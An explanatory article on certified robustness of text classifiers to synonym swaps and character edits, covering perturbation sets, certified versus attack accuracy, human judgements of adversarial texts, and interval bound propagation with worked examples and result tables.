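# Certified robustness of text classifiers to word substitutions and character edits

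## What a robustness certificate for a text classifier states

A text classifier gives a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or a topic for a news article. Most recent classifiers are neural networks, and a small edit, such as swapping in a synonym or making a typo, can change their output. Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that tries to rule this out by proof. A robustness certificate is a proof, for one classifier and one text, that the label stays the same under every edit in a stated set.

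A text classifier first splits the text into units, which may be words, single characters, or tokens (short runs of characters grouped by a program called a tokenizer). It then replaces each unit with its embedding, a vector of numbers. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) uses 300 numbers per word, so a 200-word review becomes a sequence of 200 such vectors. The network uses this sequence to compute a score for each label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score. Near-synonyms have different embeddings, so replacing a word with a near-synonym usually changes the scores.

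A small edit to a text sometimes changes the label a classifier gives it. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained a network on IMDB, a collection of film reviews. One review contained the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". The network labelled it negative, but switched to positive when "discovered" replaced "found". Of the errors that a search for harmful word swaps caused in this network, 92% were on reviews it had first labelled correctly with more than 70% confidence. Changing a single letter can also change the label. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) tested a sentiment classifier that labelled "you've seen them a million times" negative, but labelled it positive when "seen" became "sern".

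Many defences train the network to withstand known attacks, but new attacks have repeatedly broken them. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) note in *RS-Del* that six of nine defences accepted for a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 had been broken months before it opened. A proof of robustness guarantees that no later attack can succeed using only the edits it covers.

### The definition, and what it is relative to

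Let f be the classifier, x a text, and N(x) the perturbation set, meaning the collection of altered texts under consideration. A certificate is a guarantee that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in N(x).

The guarantee covers only this f, so anyone who retrains the network has to compute the certificates again. Some methods wrap the original network in a procedure that adds random noise to the text, and their certificates hold only for the wrapped classifier.

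The certificate also applies only to this x, so a test set of 1,000 reviews needs 1,000 certificates. In deployment, a filter receives a text that someone may already have altered, and its operator never sees the original. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) therefore applies the certificate to the inverse set, which contains every text from which the received one could have come. For letter substitutions, this is the same as the set of texts an attacker could make from the received one, since each substitution can be reversed. If the attacker can only insert words, the defender has to cover deletions from the received text.

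The choice of the set N(x) matters most, and sets that permit the same number of edits can differ greatly in size. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues allowed each letter to be replaced by one neighbouring letter on the keyboard. A single replacement could produce at most 206 variants of any sentence in their sentiment test set. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) allowed any single character to be inserted, deleted or replaced, which raised the maximum to 33,742. Both sets could be described as allowing "one typo", but a certificate for the smaller set does not cover the other variants in the larger one.

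Researchers usually specify N(x) either by a synonym set for each word, which lists its permitted replacements, or by a limit on some distance from x. Two distances recur. The Hamming distance between two texts of equal length is the number of positions at which they differ. The edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Take these two sentences, counting in words and ignoring capitals:

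- Honestly a great film
- A great film honestly

The two four-word texts differ at every position, so their Hamming distance is 4, the largest possible. Their edit distance is 2, because deleting "honestly" from the front and inserting it at the end turns the first into the second. Edit distance is also defined for texts of different lengths, while Hamming distance is not.

A short recursion computes the edit distance between two texts. If one text is empty, the distance is the number of units in the other. If the first units match, the distance is the same as it is with both removed. If they differ, the distance is 1 plus the smallest distance left after removing the first unit of one text, of the other, or of both. The units may be words, characters or bytes, and the result depends on this choice. For either distance, the certified radius of x is the largest distance within which a method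 has proved the label constant.

### The cost of checking every variant

Since the number of variants is finite, the obvious method is to run the classifier on all of them, but this is practical only for short texts and few edits. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, and the keyboard rule permits one wrong key for each. There are 26 ways to make one slip, 325 ways to make two and 2,600 ways to make three, or 2,951 variants in all. The longest sentence in the same test set has 1,436,026 variants with up to three slips.

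Synonym swaps make the number of variants grow faster, because every word may change at once and the options multiply. If each of 33 words has eight possible replacements, the text has 9³³ versions, about 3 × 10³¹. Jia and colleagues count a median of 10³¹ allowed variants per IMDB film review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. A computer that classified a million variants per second would need about 3 × 10¹⁷ years for the median review.

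These figures are for checking variants one at a time, and other procedures can be faster. Jia and colleagues computed certificates for 1,000 IMDB reviews in five seconds using interval bounds, which are lower and upper limits on each quantity in the network that hold for all variants at once. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* that finding the exact radius within which a network's label is constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every network. But a certificate requires only a lower bound on that radius, for one network and one text.

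Certificates are sound but not complete. A certificate guarantees that the label is constant across all allowed variants of a text, but the label may also be constant when the method finds no certificate. Showing that a classifier is not robust at x requires an actual variant with a different label. Without either a certificate or such a variant, robustness at x is undecided.

### Certain and probable certificates

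Interval bounds yield deterministic certificates, which hold with certainty, while randomized smoothing, the main alternative, yields probabilistic ones. *CluCERT* (2025) defines a smoothed text classifier as one that gives x the label a base classifier would most often assign to randomly altered copies of x. The size of the majority determines how far x can change before the smoothed classifier's label could change. Computing that majority exactly would again require too many copies, so practitioners estimate it from a sample. In one comparison, Abad Rocamora and colleagues drew 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 more to bound the majority from below with 95% confidence.

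The 95% is the level of confidence that every variant in the set keeps the label, not the share of variants that do. The remaining 5% is the permitted chance that an unlucky sample leads to a false certificate.

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee that is faster to compute. Their method limits how often, on average over future inputs, it approves an input whose label an alteration has changed. In a test on images, this cut the certification step from 1,950 runs of the network per image to one. But an average gives no assurance about any particular input, so an approval is not a certificate in the sense defined above.

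### Four accuracies

Researchers evaluate a classifier as a whole on a test set of texts whose correct labels are known. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every alteration in the perturbation set. Computing robust accuracy usually takes too much computation, so researchers use two substitutes. Attack accuracy is the share of texts still labelled correctly after a search for harmful alterations, and certified accuracy is the share that have both a correct label and a certificate.

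Suppose a test set holds ten texts, with the following results:

| Text | Label of the original | Allowed variants | Search for a harmful variant | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | none changes the label | finds nothing | yes |
| 5–6 | right | none changes the label | finds nothing | no |
| 7 | right | one changes the label | misses it | no |
| 8 | right | one changes the label | finds it | no |
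| 9 | wrong | none changes the label | not needed | yes |
| 10 | wrong | some change the label | not needed | no |

Clean accuracy is 80% (texts 1 to 8) and robust accuracy is 60% (texts 1 to 6). Attack accuracy is 70%, because the attack tries only some of the variants and happens to miss those that the classifier gets wrong for text 7. Attack accuracy can never fall below robust accuracy, since a robust text withstands every variant, including those the attack tries. Certified accuracy can never exceed robust accuracy, because a correct label with a valid certificate guarantees a correct label on every variant. Here it is 40%, since texts 5 and 6 are robust but have not been proved so. If the certificates are probabilistic, this lower bound on robust accuracy has a small chance of being wrong.

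The two bounds vary widely in how close they come to the true robust accuracy. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured all four quantities for a small network that sorts news articles from the AG News collection, allowing one character edit. Clean accuracy was 74.80%, attack accuracy 62.20% and certified accuracy 38.80%. Checking every variant gave the exact robust accuracy, 62.07%. The attack was therefore almost perfect, but about 23% of the articles were robust and had no certificate.

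Huang, Stanforth and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier to resist a particular attack, then ran that attack on it, allowing up to three keyboard typos. The classifier's accuracy under attack was 74.9%, but an exhaustive check of the allowed typos put its robust accuracy at 25.8%. A classifier trained for certification scored 73.1% on both tests, so attack accuracy alone would have made it look slightly worse.

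Some published figures are mislabelled. Bouri and colleagues report a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a network that sorts questions from Yahoo! Answers by topic. Their results table shows that this is the share of texts that survived one attack, among 1,000 that the network had already labelled correctly. It is therefore an attack accuracy, which is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The network's clean accuracy of 63.3% is measured over all test texts, and on that base the attack accuracy would be about 57% (90.7% of 63.3%).

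### A constant label and a right label

Text 9 in the table has a certificate and a wrong label. The definition allows this because f(x′) = f(x) requires only that the label stay the same, not that it be correct. The survey by Goyal and colleagues therefore separates certified accuracy from the certificate ratio, which is the share of all test inputs that have a certificate, whether or not their label is correct. The ratio in the toy example is 50%. In a test of randomized smoothing on photographs, Zargarbashi and colleagues report a ratio of 70.06% and a certified accuracy of 56.08%, so about 14% of the images had a wrong label that was provably constant.

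A classifier that gives every text the same label has a certificate for every input and every perturbation set, but it is useless. Training for robustness can push a classifier towards this behaviour. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues heavily penalised a sentiment network for its sensitivity to edits, one version reached a clean accuracy of 56.2% and a certified accuracy of 55.7%. A constant classifier would have scored 55.7% on the same data.

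Certified accuracy excludes original texts that the classifier mislabels, but it assumes that the correct label for x is also correct for every text in N(x). An edit can change the correct label. For example, "The ending is not good" and "The ending is now good" differ by one character. A classifier certified at edit distance 1 on the first sentence must give both the same label, so it mislabels one of them. If it labels the first sentence correctly, that sentence still counts toward certified accuracy.

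In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured this effect on images of handwritten digits. They took a network with a certified accuracy of 87% for changes of up to 0.4 in the brightness of each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit, they altered digits so that people would read them as different digits. The network agreed with human readers on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. Its certificates were valid, but it kept its original label on images whose correct label had changed.

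A better distance would avoid the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task itself. If a distance always placed inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different correct labels, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify every input, because each input would share its label with the nearest example.

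## Which edits are allowed, and whether they preserve the label

A film review can have 10³¹ variants, too many for people to check that each one keeps the correct label. Researchers instead write rules meant to allow only edits that preserve the label, and several groups have asked people whether such edits do preserve it.

### Synonym sets

Most synonym sets come from word vectors. Vectors learned from a large body of text are similar for words that occur in similar contexts, so "good" is near "excellent" but also near "bad". A procedure called counter-fitting adjusts the learned vectors, moving known synonyms closer together and known antonyms further apart. These pairs come from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and WordNet, a dictionary database that groups English words by sense.

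Alzantot and colleagues (2018) used counter-fitted vectors to attack sentiment classifiers in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, and Jia and colleagues adapted their rule for choosing substitutes to certificates. The rule takes a word's eight nearest neighbours and discards any beyond a fixed distance. A language model then estimates the probability of the passage from six words before the word to six words after it, once with the original word and once with each remaining candidate. A candidate stays if it lowers the log probability by no more than 5, so it may make the passage up to about 150 times less probable.

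Jia and colleagues made one change that matters for any proof. The original attack swaps one word at a time, then recomputes the neighbours and the language-model scores from the altered text. It can therefore replace the same word repeatedly and drift away from the original meaning. One swap can also permit or forbid a swap elsewhere, so the set of reachable texts has no simple description. Jia and colleagues compute the lists once, from the original text, and let each word change only once. If S(x, i) is the list for the i-th word, including the word itself, then

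N(x) = all texts x′ whose i-th word is in S(x, i), for every i.

Each position now has a fixed list of allowed replacements, regardless of which words are chosen at other positions. But the filter tests each replacement only among the original words, so it can miss replacements that don't work together. In one altered review, "how times I've seen it" became "how period I've watched it".

The counter-fitted vocabulary has 50,000 words, and 24,389 of them have no neighbour close enough to replace them. Words outside the vocabulary have no replacements either. A network that bases its labels on words without replacements could therefore be easy to certify. To limit this, Jia and colleagues deleted every out-of-vocabulary word from the IMDB reviews, but the 24,389 vocabulary words without replacements remained.

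Huang, Stanforth and colleagues took their synonyms from PPDB and kept only pairs with the same detailed part of speech, so that a noun cannot replace a verb. They also capped the number of swaps, and with up to three, no sentence in their sentiment test set had more than 5,136 variants. The filter still allowed some odd pairs, such as "fails loudly in execution" becoming "fails aloud in execution", which changed a classifier's prediction from negative to positive. "Aloud" is an adverb like "loudly", but it has the wrong sense here. A reader would still take the sentence as criticism, so the classifier's new prediction is an error.

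Another option is to set a threshold on cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two word vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) accepts as a synonym any word whose similarity to the original is at least 0.8. A word with many close neighbours therefore gets a long list of synonyms, and an isolated word gets none. *Text-CRS* (2023) also ranks the synonyms within a list. Its random swaps replace "good" with a close synonym more often than with "admirable", the most distant synonym on the list.

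How many of these neighbours are really synonyms? Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, checked them against WordNet. They started from words in news articles that had been replaced by TextFooler, an attack that swaps in nearby words until the classifier's label changes. For each one they collected the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours. On average, these contained:

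| Relation to the original word | Number out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Synonym in the sense used in the text | 0.22 |
| Synonym in some other sense | 1.01 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 |
| Antonym | 0 |
| None of these | 27.22 |

Replacing a word with a synonym for one of its other senses can change the meaning considerably. WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for "recommend" as used in "I highly recommend it", but lists "urge" under a different sense of the word.

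These figures probably make certified sets look worse than they are. Jia and colleagues use eight neighbours, not 30, and add a distance limit. WordNet is also a strict standard for sentiment. Changing "three great actors" to "three great protagonists" produces poor English but keeps the praise.

A similarity threshold can keep out most antonyms but still admit many synonyms in the wrong sense. Chiang and Lee measured how well cosine similarity separates synonyms in the right sense from other words, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.980 against antonyms, 0.627 against synonyms in the wrong sense, and 0.433 against other forms of the same word.

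### Typo models

A typo model specifies which character edits are allowed and how many, without checking whether they change the meaning. It assumes that a reader will recover the intended word. The keyboard rule of Huang, Stanforth and colleagues only allows each character to be replaced with one adjacent key, so it leaves out dropped, doubled and swapped letters, which are common in real typing.

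The any-character rule of Abad Rocamora and colleagues covers dropped and doubled letters. With an alphabet of k symbols, a text of n characters has n possible deletions, n(k − 1) substitutions and (n + 1)k insertions. The total is (2n + 1)k edits, though some produce the same text. A 40-character sentence with 27 symbols (the letters and the space) has 2,187 possible edits, compared with at most 40 under the keyboard rule. Swapping two adjacent letters takes two of these edits.

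Readers can usually undo a typo that produces a non-word, such as "sern" for "seen", and often one that produces a real word. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues found a classifier that changed its label when "choose your reaction" became "choose tour reaction", although the intended word is obvious. But readers may not notice a typo when the new word also fits the sentence. P is next to L on an American keyboard, so a single slip can turn "the jokes lack punch" into "the jokes pack punch", which means the opposite.

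### What people make of the altered texts

Developers of attacks have often tested their own altered texts, with encouraging results. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reports a study of 100 altered film-review sentences and 100 altered examples from a sentence-pair task. Judges scored each as similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average score was 0.91 for the film-review sentences and 0.86 for the sentence-pair examples.

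Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, suspected that the question was too easy, since two texts that differ in a few words look similar even if their meanings differ. They asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and those from the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues averaged 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). Jia and colleagues took their synonym rule from this genetic attack, but the version rated here can replace a word repeatedly.

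Morris and colleagues then looked for limits that people would accept. They raised the minimum cosine similarity to 0.9 between swapped words and to 0.98 between sentence embeddings, and added a grammar checker. The table shows TextFooler's results against BERT, a widely used language model, before and after these changes.

| Test set | Meaning rating before | Meaning rating after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
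|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of the attack's apparent success therefore depended on swaps that people did not think preserved the meaning. The 0.8 threshold in *SAFER* is looser than the 0.9 found here, although the two may not be directly comparable because the vectors were processed differently.

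In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers rate single word swaps from four attacks on a scale from 1 to 7. For each attack, the workers rated 100 swaps shown as bare word pairs and 100 shown within a short stretch of text. In context, only 24% of TextFooler's swaps scored above 5, the rating for "somewhat agree" that the meaning survives. The share was 3% for BAE, an attack that uses a language model to propose words that fit the gap.

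An attack usually changes several words, which makes it less likely to preserve the meaning. If a share q of swaps is acceptable and swaps are independent, then k swaps are all acceptable with probability qᵏ, or about 1.4% for q = 0.24 and k = 3. Hauser and colleagues averaged over the number of words each attack changed and estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. The same calculation applies to a perturbation set in which every word may change. Even if 95% of swaps were acceptable, a text with 33 swaps would contain only acceptable ones about 18% of the time.

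A certificate concerns the label, which can stay correct even when edits change the meaning considerably. Jia and colleagues used a review saying that Jim Carrey "shines in this beautiful movie". After word substitutions, he "stars in this handsome movie", which is odd but still positive.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people to test whether altered reviews kept their labels. Each participant judged the sentiment of five original and five altered reviews, all up to 50 words long. The altered reviews were generated by nine attacks. Participants gave the reference label to 88.78% of the originals and 71.86% of the altered reviews.

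The attacks varied widely in how often they preserved the label. Participants gave the reference label to only 55.4% of the texts from BAE and from CLARE, another attack that uses a language model to propose words. They gave it to 84.2% of the texts from Jia and colleagues' faster version of the genetic attack, which was not significantly below the rate for the originals. This is the best available evidence that the eight-neighbour rule usually keeps the label, but the study's design implies only about 210 judgements per attack, too few to rule out a gap of several points. The same attack scored 2.67 out of 4 for preserving meaning, the highest of the nine, so its texts kept their sentiment better than their exact content.

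Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, reached a harsher verdict on attacks against sentiment classifiers, concluding that they partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment itself, especially in short Yelp reviews with a clear opinion. Crowd workers judged 50 altered texts for each of three attacks at each of two attack strengths. The classifier's prediction had changed from positive to negative for half of the texts and from negative to positive for the other half. Workers had to pass a quiz and answer at least 80% of hidden control questions correctly. TextFooler was among the better attacks at preserving sentiment.

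Newer results from misinformation detection are worse. The CheckThat! Lab, a research competition, invited teams in 2024 to fool classifiers without changing the meaning of the texts, and human judges checked a sample. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that only 11% of one team's texts kept their meaning. For another team, described in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), the judges found that 7% of the texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. That team removed words as well as replacing them, and it chose replacements with a language model that suggests words that fit the context, including words with the opposite meaning. Almost all of its judged texts targeted a classifier trained to resist attacks, which probably required heavier editing.

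### Attack outputs are not a random sample

In all these studies, people judged texts that an attack had selected because the classifier's label changed. Such texts are more likely than others to have a new correct label, because a good classifier should change its output when the sentiment changes. Suppose that 1% of the variants in a perturbation set have a new correct label, and that the classifier switches its label on 80% of those and, by mistake, on 2% of the rest. Then 0.8% of all variants are justified switches and 1.98% are mistaken ones. An attack that picked at random among the switches would return a variant with a new correct label 29% of the time, compared with 1% if it picked at random from the whole set.

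*perturber* (Tran, 2026) gives some evidence on edits that were not chosen to fool a classifier. A language model compared 313 pairs of original and altered texts. It judged that all the formatting changes preserved the meaning, but only 74% of the word-level edits did. These included typos, dropped function words and split words as well as synonyms. The figure was 15% for edits designed to alter the content, so the model could detect changes in meaning. However, the edits do not come from a certified set, and a model's judgments may differ from a person's. None of the studies above asked people to label random members of a certified set.

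Even a good result from such a sample would not show that every variant keeps its label, and a certificate covers every variant. If one variant in a million had a different correct label, a review with 10³¹ variants would have 10²⁵ such variants. A classifier that labeled the original review correctly and was certified on it would mislabel all of them.

Whether a swap keeps the label also depends on the task. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore", which keeps the meaning but changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time. A synonym set that preserves sentiment labels may therefore change the correct labels for another task on the same texts.

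### A ceiling on certified radii

The keyboard rule excludes the edit from "The ending is not good" to "The ending is now good", since T and W are not neighbours, but the any-character rule allows it. Under that rule, a classifier that labels both sentences correctly cannot have a certificate at edit distance 1 for either. A better proof method would not help, because the correct label changes within that distance.

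The same reasoning gives a limit for any pair of texts. Let x and y have different correct labels, let d be the edit distance between them, and let the classifier be right on both. Write r(x) and r(y) for their certified radii. Then

r(x) + r(y) ≤ d − 1.

To see why, suppose the radii add up to d or more. A shortest route from x to y consists of d single edits. Let z be the text reached after r(x) of those edits, or y itself if r(x) is larger than d. Since z is within r(x) of x, it has the same label as x. At most r(y) edits remain between z and y, so z also has the same label as y. But x and y have different labels, so the radii must add up to less than d.

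Three character edits turn "The film was good" into "The film was bad", for example by changing "good" to "god", "gad" and then "bad". If a classifier gives the two sentences different labels, their certified radii can therefore add up to at most 2. A certificate for two typos on one sentence rules out a certificate for even one typo on the other. The same limit applies to a text of any length if changing "is" to "isn't", which takes three insertions, reverses its label. If edits are counted in words, inserting "not" is a single edit, so both radii must be 0 wherever it reverses the label.

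The argument also works for Hamming distance, and a version of it holds for synonym sets. If N(x) and N(y) share a text, a classifier that labels x and y differently cannot have certificates for both. Suppose "decent" is on the lists for both "excellent" and "mediocre". Then "the meal was excellent" and "the meal was mediocre" share the variant "the meal was decent", so if the classifier labels them differently, at most one can have a certificate.

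The ceiling applies to a classifier that is right on both texts, but certified accuracy can exceed it on a test set that contains only one of them. For example, a classifier could reach 100% certified accuracy at edit distance 3 on 100 short reviews whose sentiment reverses when "is" becomes "isn't". It would then score 0% on the 100 reversed reviews.

### Insensitivity to edits that matter

Such a classifier is insensitive, the opposite of brittle. It keeps its label when the label should change. Tramèr and colleagues call inputs that expose this fault invariance-based adversarial examples, and they used altered digits to show that a classifier with valid certificates can have it.

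Language models have this fault too. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, deleted the least important words of each input one by one. Models often gave their original answer when only one or two words were left, too few for a person to make sense of. Welbl and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, changed questions so that the old answer no longer applied, for example by replacing a name. They found many cases in which a model gave the same answer with higher confidence.

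Contrast sets test for this fault systematically. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to existing test items, usually in ways that change the correct answer. Models did markedly worse on the edited items than on the originals.

Certified accuracy does not test whether the allowed edits preserve the label, and a higher score can reflect more errors. If y is in N(x) but has a different correct label, any classifier certified as correct on x is wrong on y. Training that rewards certificates also rewards this error. A contrast set made from edits inside N(x) would show how often this happens, because each edit that changed the correct label would identify an input on which the classifier should not be certified.

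Robustness to word substitutions is a necessary property of a model that understands language only if every allowed substitution preserves the label. If a substitution changes the correct label, a model that understands both texts will label them differently, and so will not be robust by the definition. Jia and colleagues call this robustness "a necessary (but not sufficient) property of models that truly understand language", but they say only that they chose their substitution sets so that an altered text is likely to keep its label.

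The claim becomes true if N(x) is restricted to texts with the same correct label as x, because a classifier that is always right must be robust over that set. But constructing the set, like finding a perfect distance, requires solving the classification task first.

The remark's other claim, that robustness is not sufficient, holds without that condition. One of the networks that Jia and colleagues certified averages the word vectors in a review, so word order doesn't affect its output. It must give "funny, not boring" and "boring, not funny" the same label, but it can be certified as robust on both.

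## Interval bounds over word and character substitutions

The interval bounds used in deterministic certificates come from interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP starts with lower and upper limits on the embeddings and computes limits for each layer in turn from them, up to the label scores. Researchers first used IBP on images, where an attacker can change each pixel by a small amount, and two groups adapted it to text in 2019.

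### A box around each synonym set

A synonym set corresponds to a few separate points in embedding space, but an interval is a continuous range. Jia and colleagues therefore draw a box around the embeddings of all the words allowed at a position. Its sides are parallel to the axes, and it is as small as possible. If φ(w)ⱼ is the j-th coordinate of the embedding of word w, the limits at position i are

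ℓᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all words w in S(x, i).

Suppose "film" has the embedding (0.2, 0.9), and its permitted replacements "movie" and "picture" have (0.4, 0.7) and (0.1, 0.8). The smallest box containing all three runs from 0.1 to 0.4 in the first coordinate and from 0.7 to 0.9 in the second. A 200-word review with 300-dimensional embeddings has 60,000 such intervals, regardless of how many variants the substitutions can produce.

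### Interval rules for each layer

Each type of layer has a rule that turns intervals for its inputs into intervals for its outputs. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and then adds a constant: z = a₁x₁ + … + aₘxₘ + b. This sum is largest when the inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and those with negative weights are at their lower limits. The midpoint μ and half-width r of the output interval are

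μ = Σ aⱼ(ℓⱼ + uⱼ)/2 + b and r = Σ |aⱼ|(uⱼ − ℓⱼ)/2,

and the output always lies between μ − r and μ + r. For z = 2x₁ − x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1, μ is 0.5 and r is 1.5, so z lies in [−1, 2].

Affine layers usually feed into an activation function such as ReLU, which returns its input if positive and 0 otherwise. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of the input interval gives the output interval. For example, [−1, 2] becomes [0, 2].

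Some networks also multiply two quantities that both depend on the text. The smallest and largest products occur when each quantity is at one of its limits, so the rule computes the four products of these limits and keeps the smallest and largest. For [−1, 2] and [3, 4], the products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the interval is [−4, 8]. A dot product is a sum of such products, so adding their lower limits and adding their upper limits gives its interval.

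The last rule covers softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Networks with attention weight each word by its share. The share of word c is exp(s_c) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where sⱼ is the score of word j. It is largest when word c has its highest possible score and every other word has its lowest. With two words whose scores lie in [0, 1] and [0, 2], the first word's share is at most e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, and at least 1/(1 + e²), or about 0.12.

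The final step compares the label scores. If the lower limit for the predicted label exceeds the upper limit for every other label, no variant can change the prediction, so the text is certified. Suppose the predicted label's score lies in [2.1, 3.0] and its only rival's in [0.4, 1.9]. The text is certified because 2.1 exceeds 1.9. If the rival's upper limit were 2.2, the text would not be certified. The prediction might still be the same for every variant, because the variant with the lowest score for one label may not have the highest score for the other.

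### When the box is too large

IBP can fail to certify a classifier that is robust. Suppose a word and its only synonym have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). The network adds the two coordinates, subtracts 0.5, and gives a positive label if the result is above zero. Both words score +0.5, so the label never changes. But the box runs from 0 to 1 in each coordinate, which puts the score in [−0.5, 1.5]. The lower limit comes from the corner (0, 0), which is not the embedding of any word. Since −0.5 is below zero, IBP gives no certificate.

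Huang, Stanforth and colleagues avoid this by using a tighter shape, which they call a simplex. It contains the original text, its variants and every weighted average of them. In the example it is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), where every point scores +0.5.

An affine function on a simplex takes its smallest and largest values at the corners, or vertices, so the method only needs to pass each vertex through the network's first layer and record the smallest and largest value of each output. An increasing activation function doesn't change which vertices give the extremes. In the example both vertices give +0.5, so the lower limit is +0.5 and the text has a certificate. From the second layer on, the method uses ordinary intervals.

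Jia and colleagues also draw the box one step later, after passing each word's embedding through a trained affine layer and a ReLU. In the example, that layer could output the sum of the coordinates, which is 1 for both words, so the interval would have no width. When they removed this layer, or drew the box before it, they could not train a network with more than 52.2% certified accuracy on their development set. Guessing between two labels would score about 50%.

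### Covering several substitutions

If an attacker can make only one edit, the vertices are the original text x and its one-edit variants p₁, …, p_M, each written as a sequence of embeddings. Allowing δ edits would add far too many vertices. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues instead keep the same M directions and move each vertex δ times as far from x:

x + δ(pₘ − x).

The enlarged simplex contains every text with up to δ edits at different positions. For example, let δ = 2, and let p₁ and p₂ each be the original text x with one edit, at different positions. The average of x + 2(p₁ − x) and x + 2(p₂ − x) is x + (p₁ − x) + (p₂ − x), which is the text with both edits. The same argument works for any δ, and if the attacker makes fewer than δ edits, x fills the remaining places in the average. For up to three keyboard typos, no sentence in their sentiment test set needs more than 207 vertices,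 even when it has over a million variants.

However, the enlarged simplex contains points that no permitted edits can reach. Suppose a text has an affine score of 1.0, and edits at three positions lower it by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. All three together reduce the score to 0.3. The enlarged simplex includes a point where the worst edit counts three times, and the resulting score of −0.2 prevents a certificate.

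A separate box for each position has the opposite weakness, because it lets every position change at once. Suppose the score starts at 1.0, each of 20 positions can lower it by 0.1, and the attacker may change three. The simplex gives the true minimum of 0.7, but the boxes give −1.0. Boxes therefore suit an attacker who may replace every word, as in the experiments of Jia and colleagues, and the simplex suits one who can make only a few edits.

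### Training for certificates

For an ordinarily trained network, the intervals are usually too wide to certify anything. Both groups therefore include the intervals in training. A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. IBP also gives an upper limit on the loss over all variants, computed with the correct label's score at its lower limit and every other score at its upper limit. Jia and colleagues minimize a mixture of the two:

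(1 − κ) × loss on the original text + κ × upper limit on the loss over all variants.

The weight κ lies between 0 and 1. Both terms are functions of the network's weights, so the usual training algorithm can reduce them together. Jia and colleagues start with boxes of zero width and gradually enlarge them to full size while raising κ from 0. Using full-sized boxes from the start lowered certified accuracy by 5 percentage points. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues similarly raise the weight on the worst case from 0 to 0.75. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training.

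Giving a word and all its neighbours the same embedding would be a simpler way to get certificates, since no swap could affect the network, but it would also give the same embedding to words with opposite meanings. Each neighbour would have to share the embedding with its own neighbours too, so the group would keep growing. Jia and colleagues found that 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary would end up in one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

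### Results for word swaps

Jia and colleagues trained three types of network on IMDB film reviews. The first averages the word vectors. The second, a convolutional network (CNN), applies the same weights to each short run of words. The third, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), reads the words in order and updates its state, a stored list of numbers, after each one. The researchers compared IBP training with ordinary training and with data augmentation, which adds four randomly altered copies of each review to the training data.

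| Network | Training | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| CNN | data augmentation | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| CNN | IBP | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| Word average | IBP | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| LSTM | ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | data augmentation | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| LSTM | IBP | 64.7% | 63.0% |

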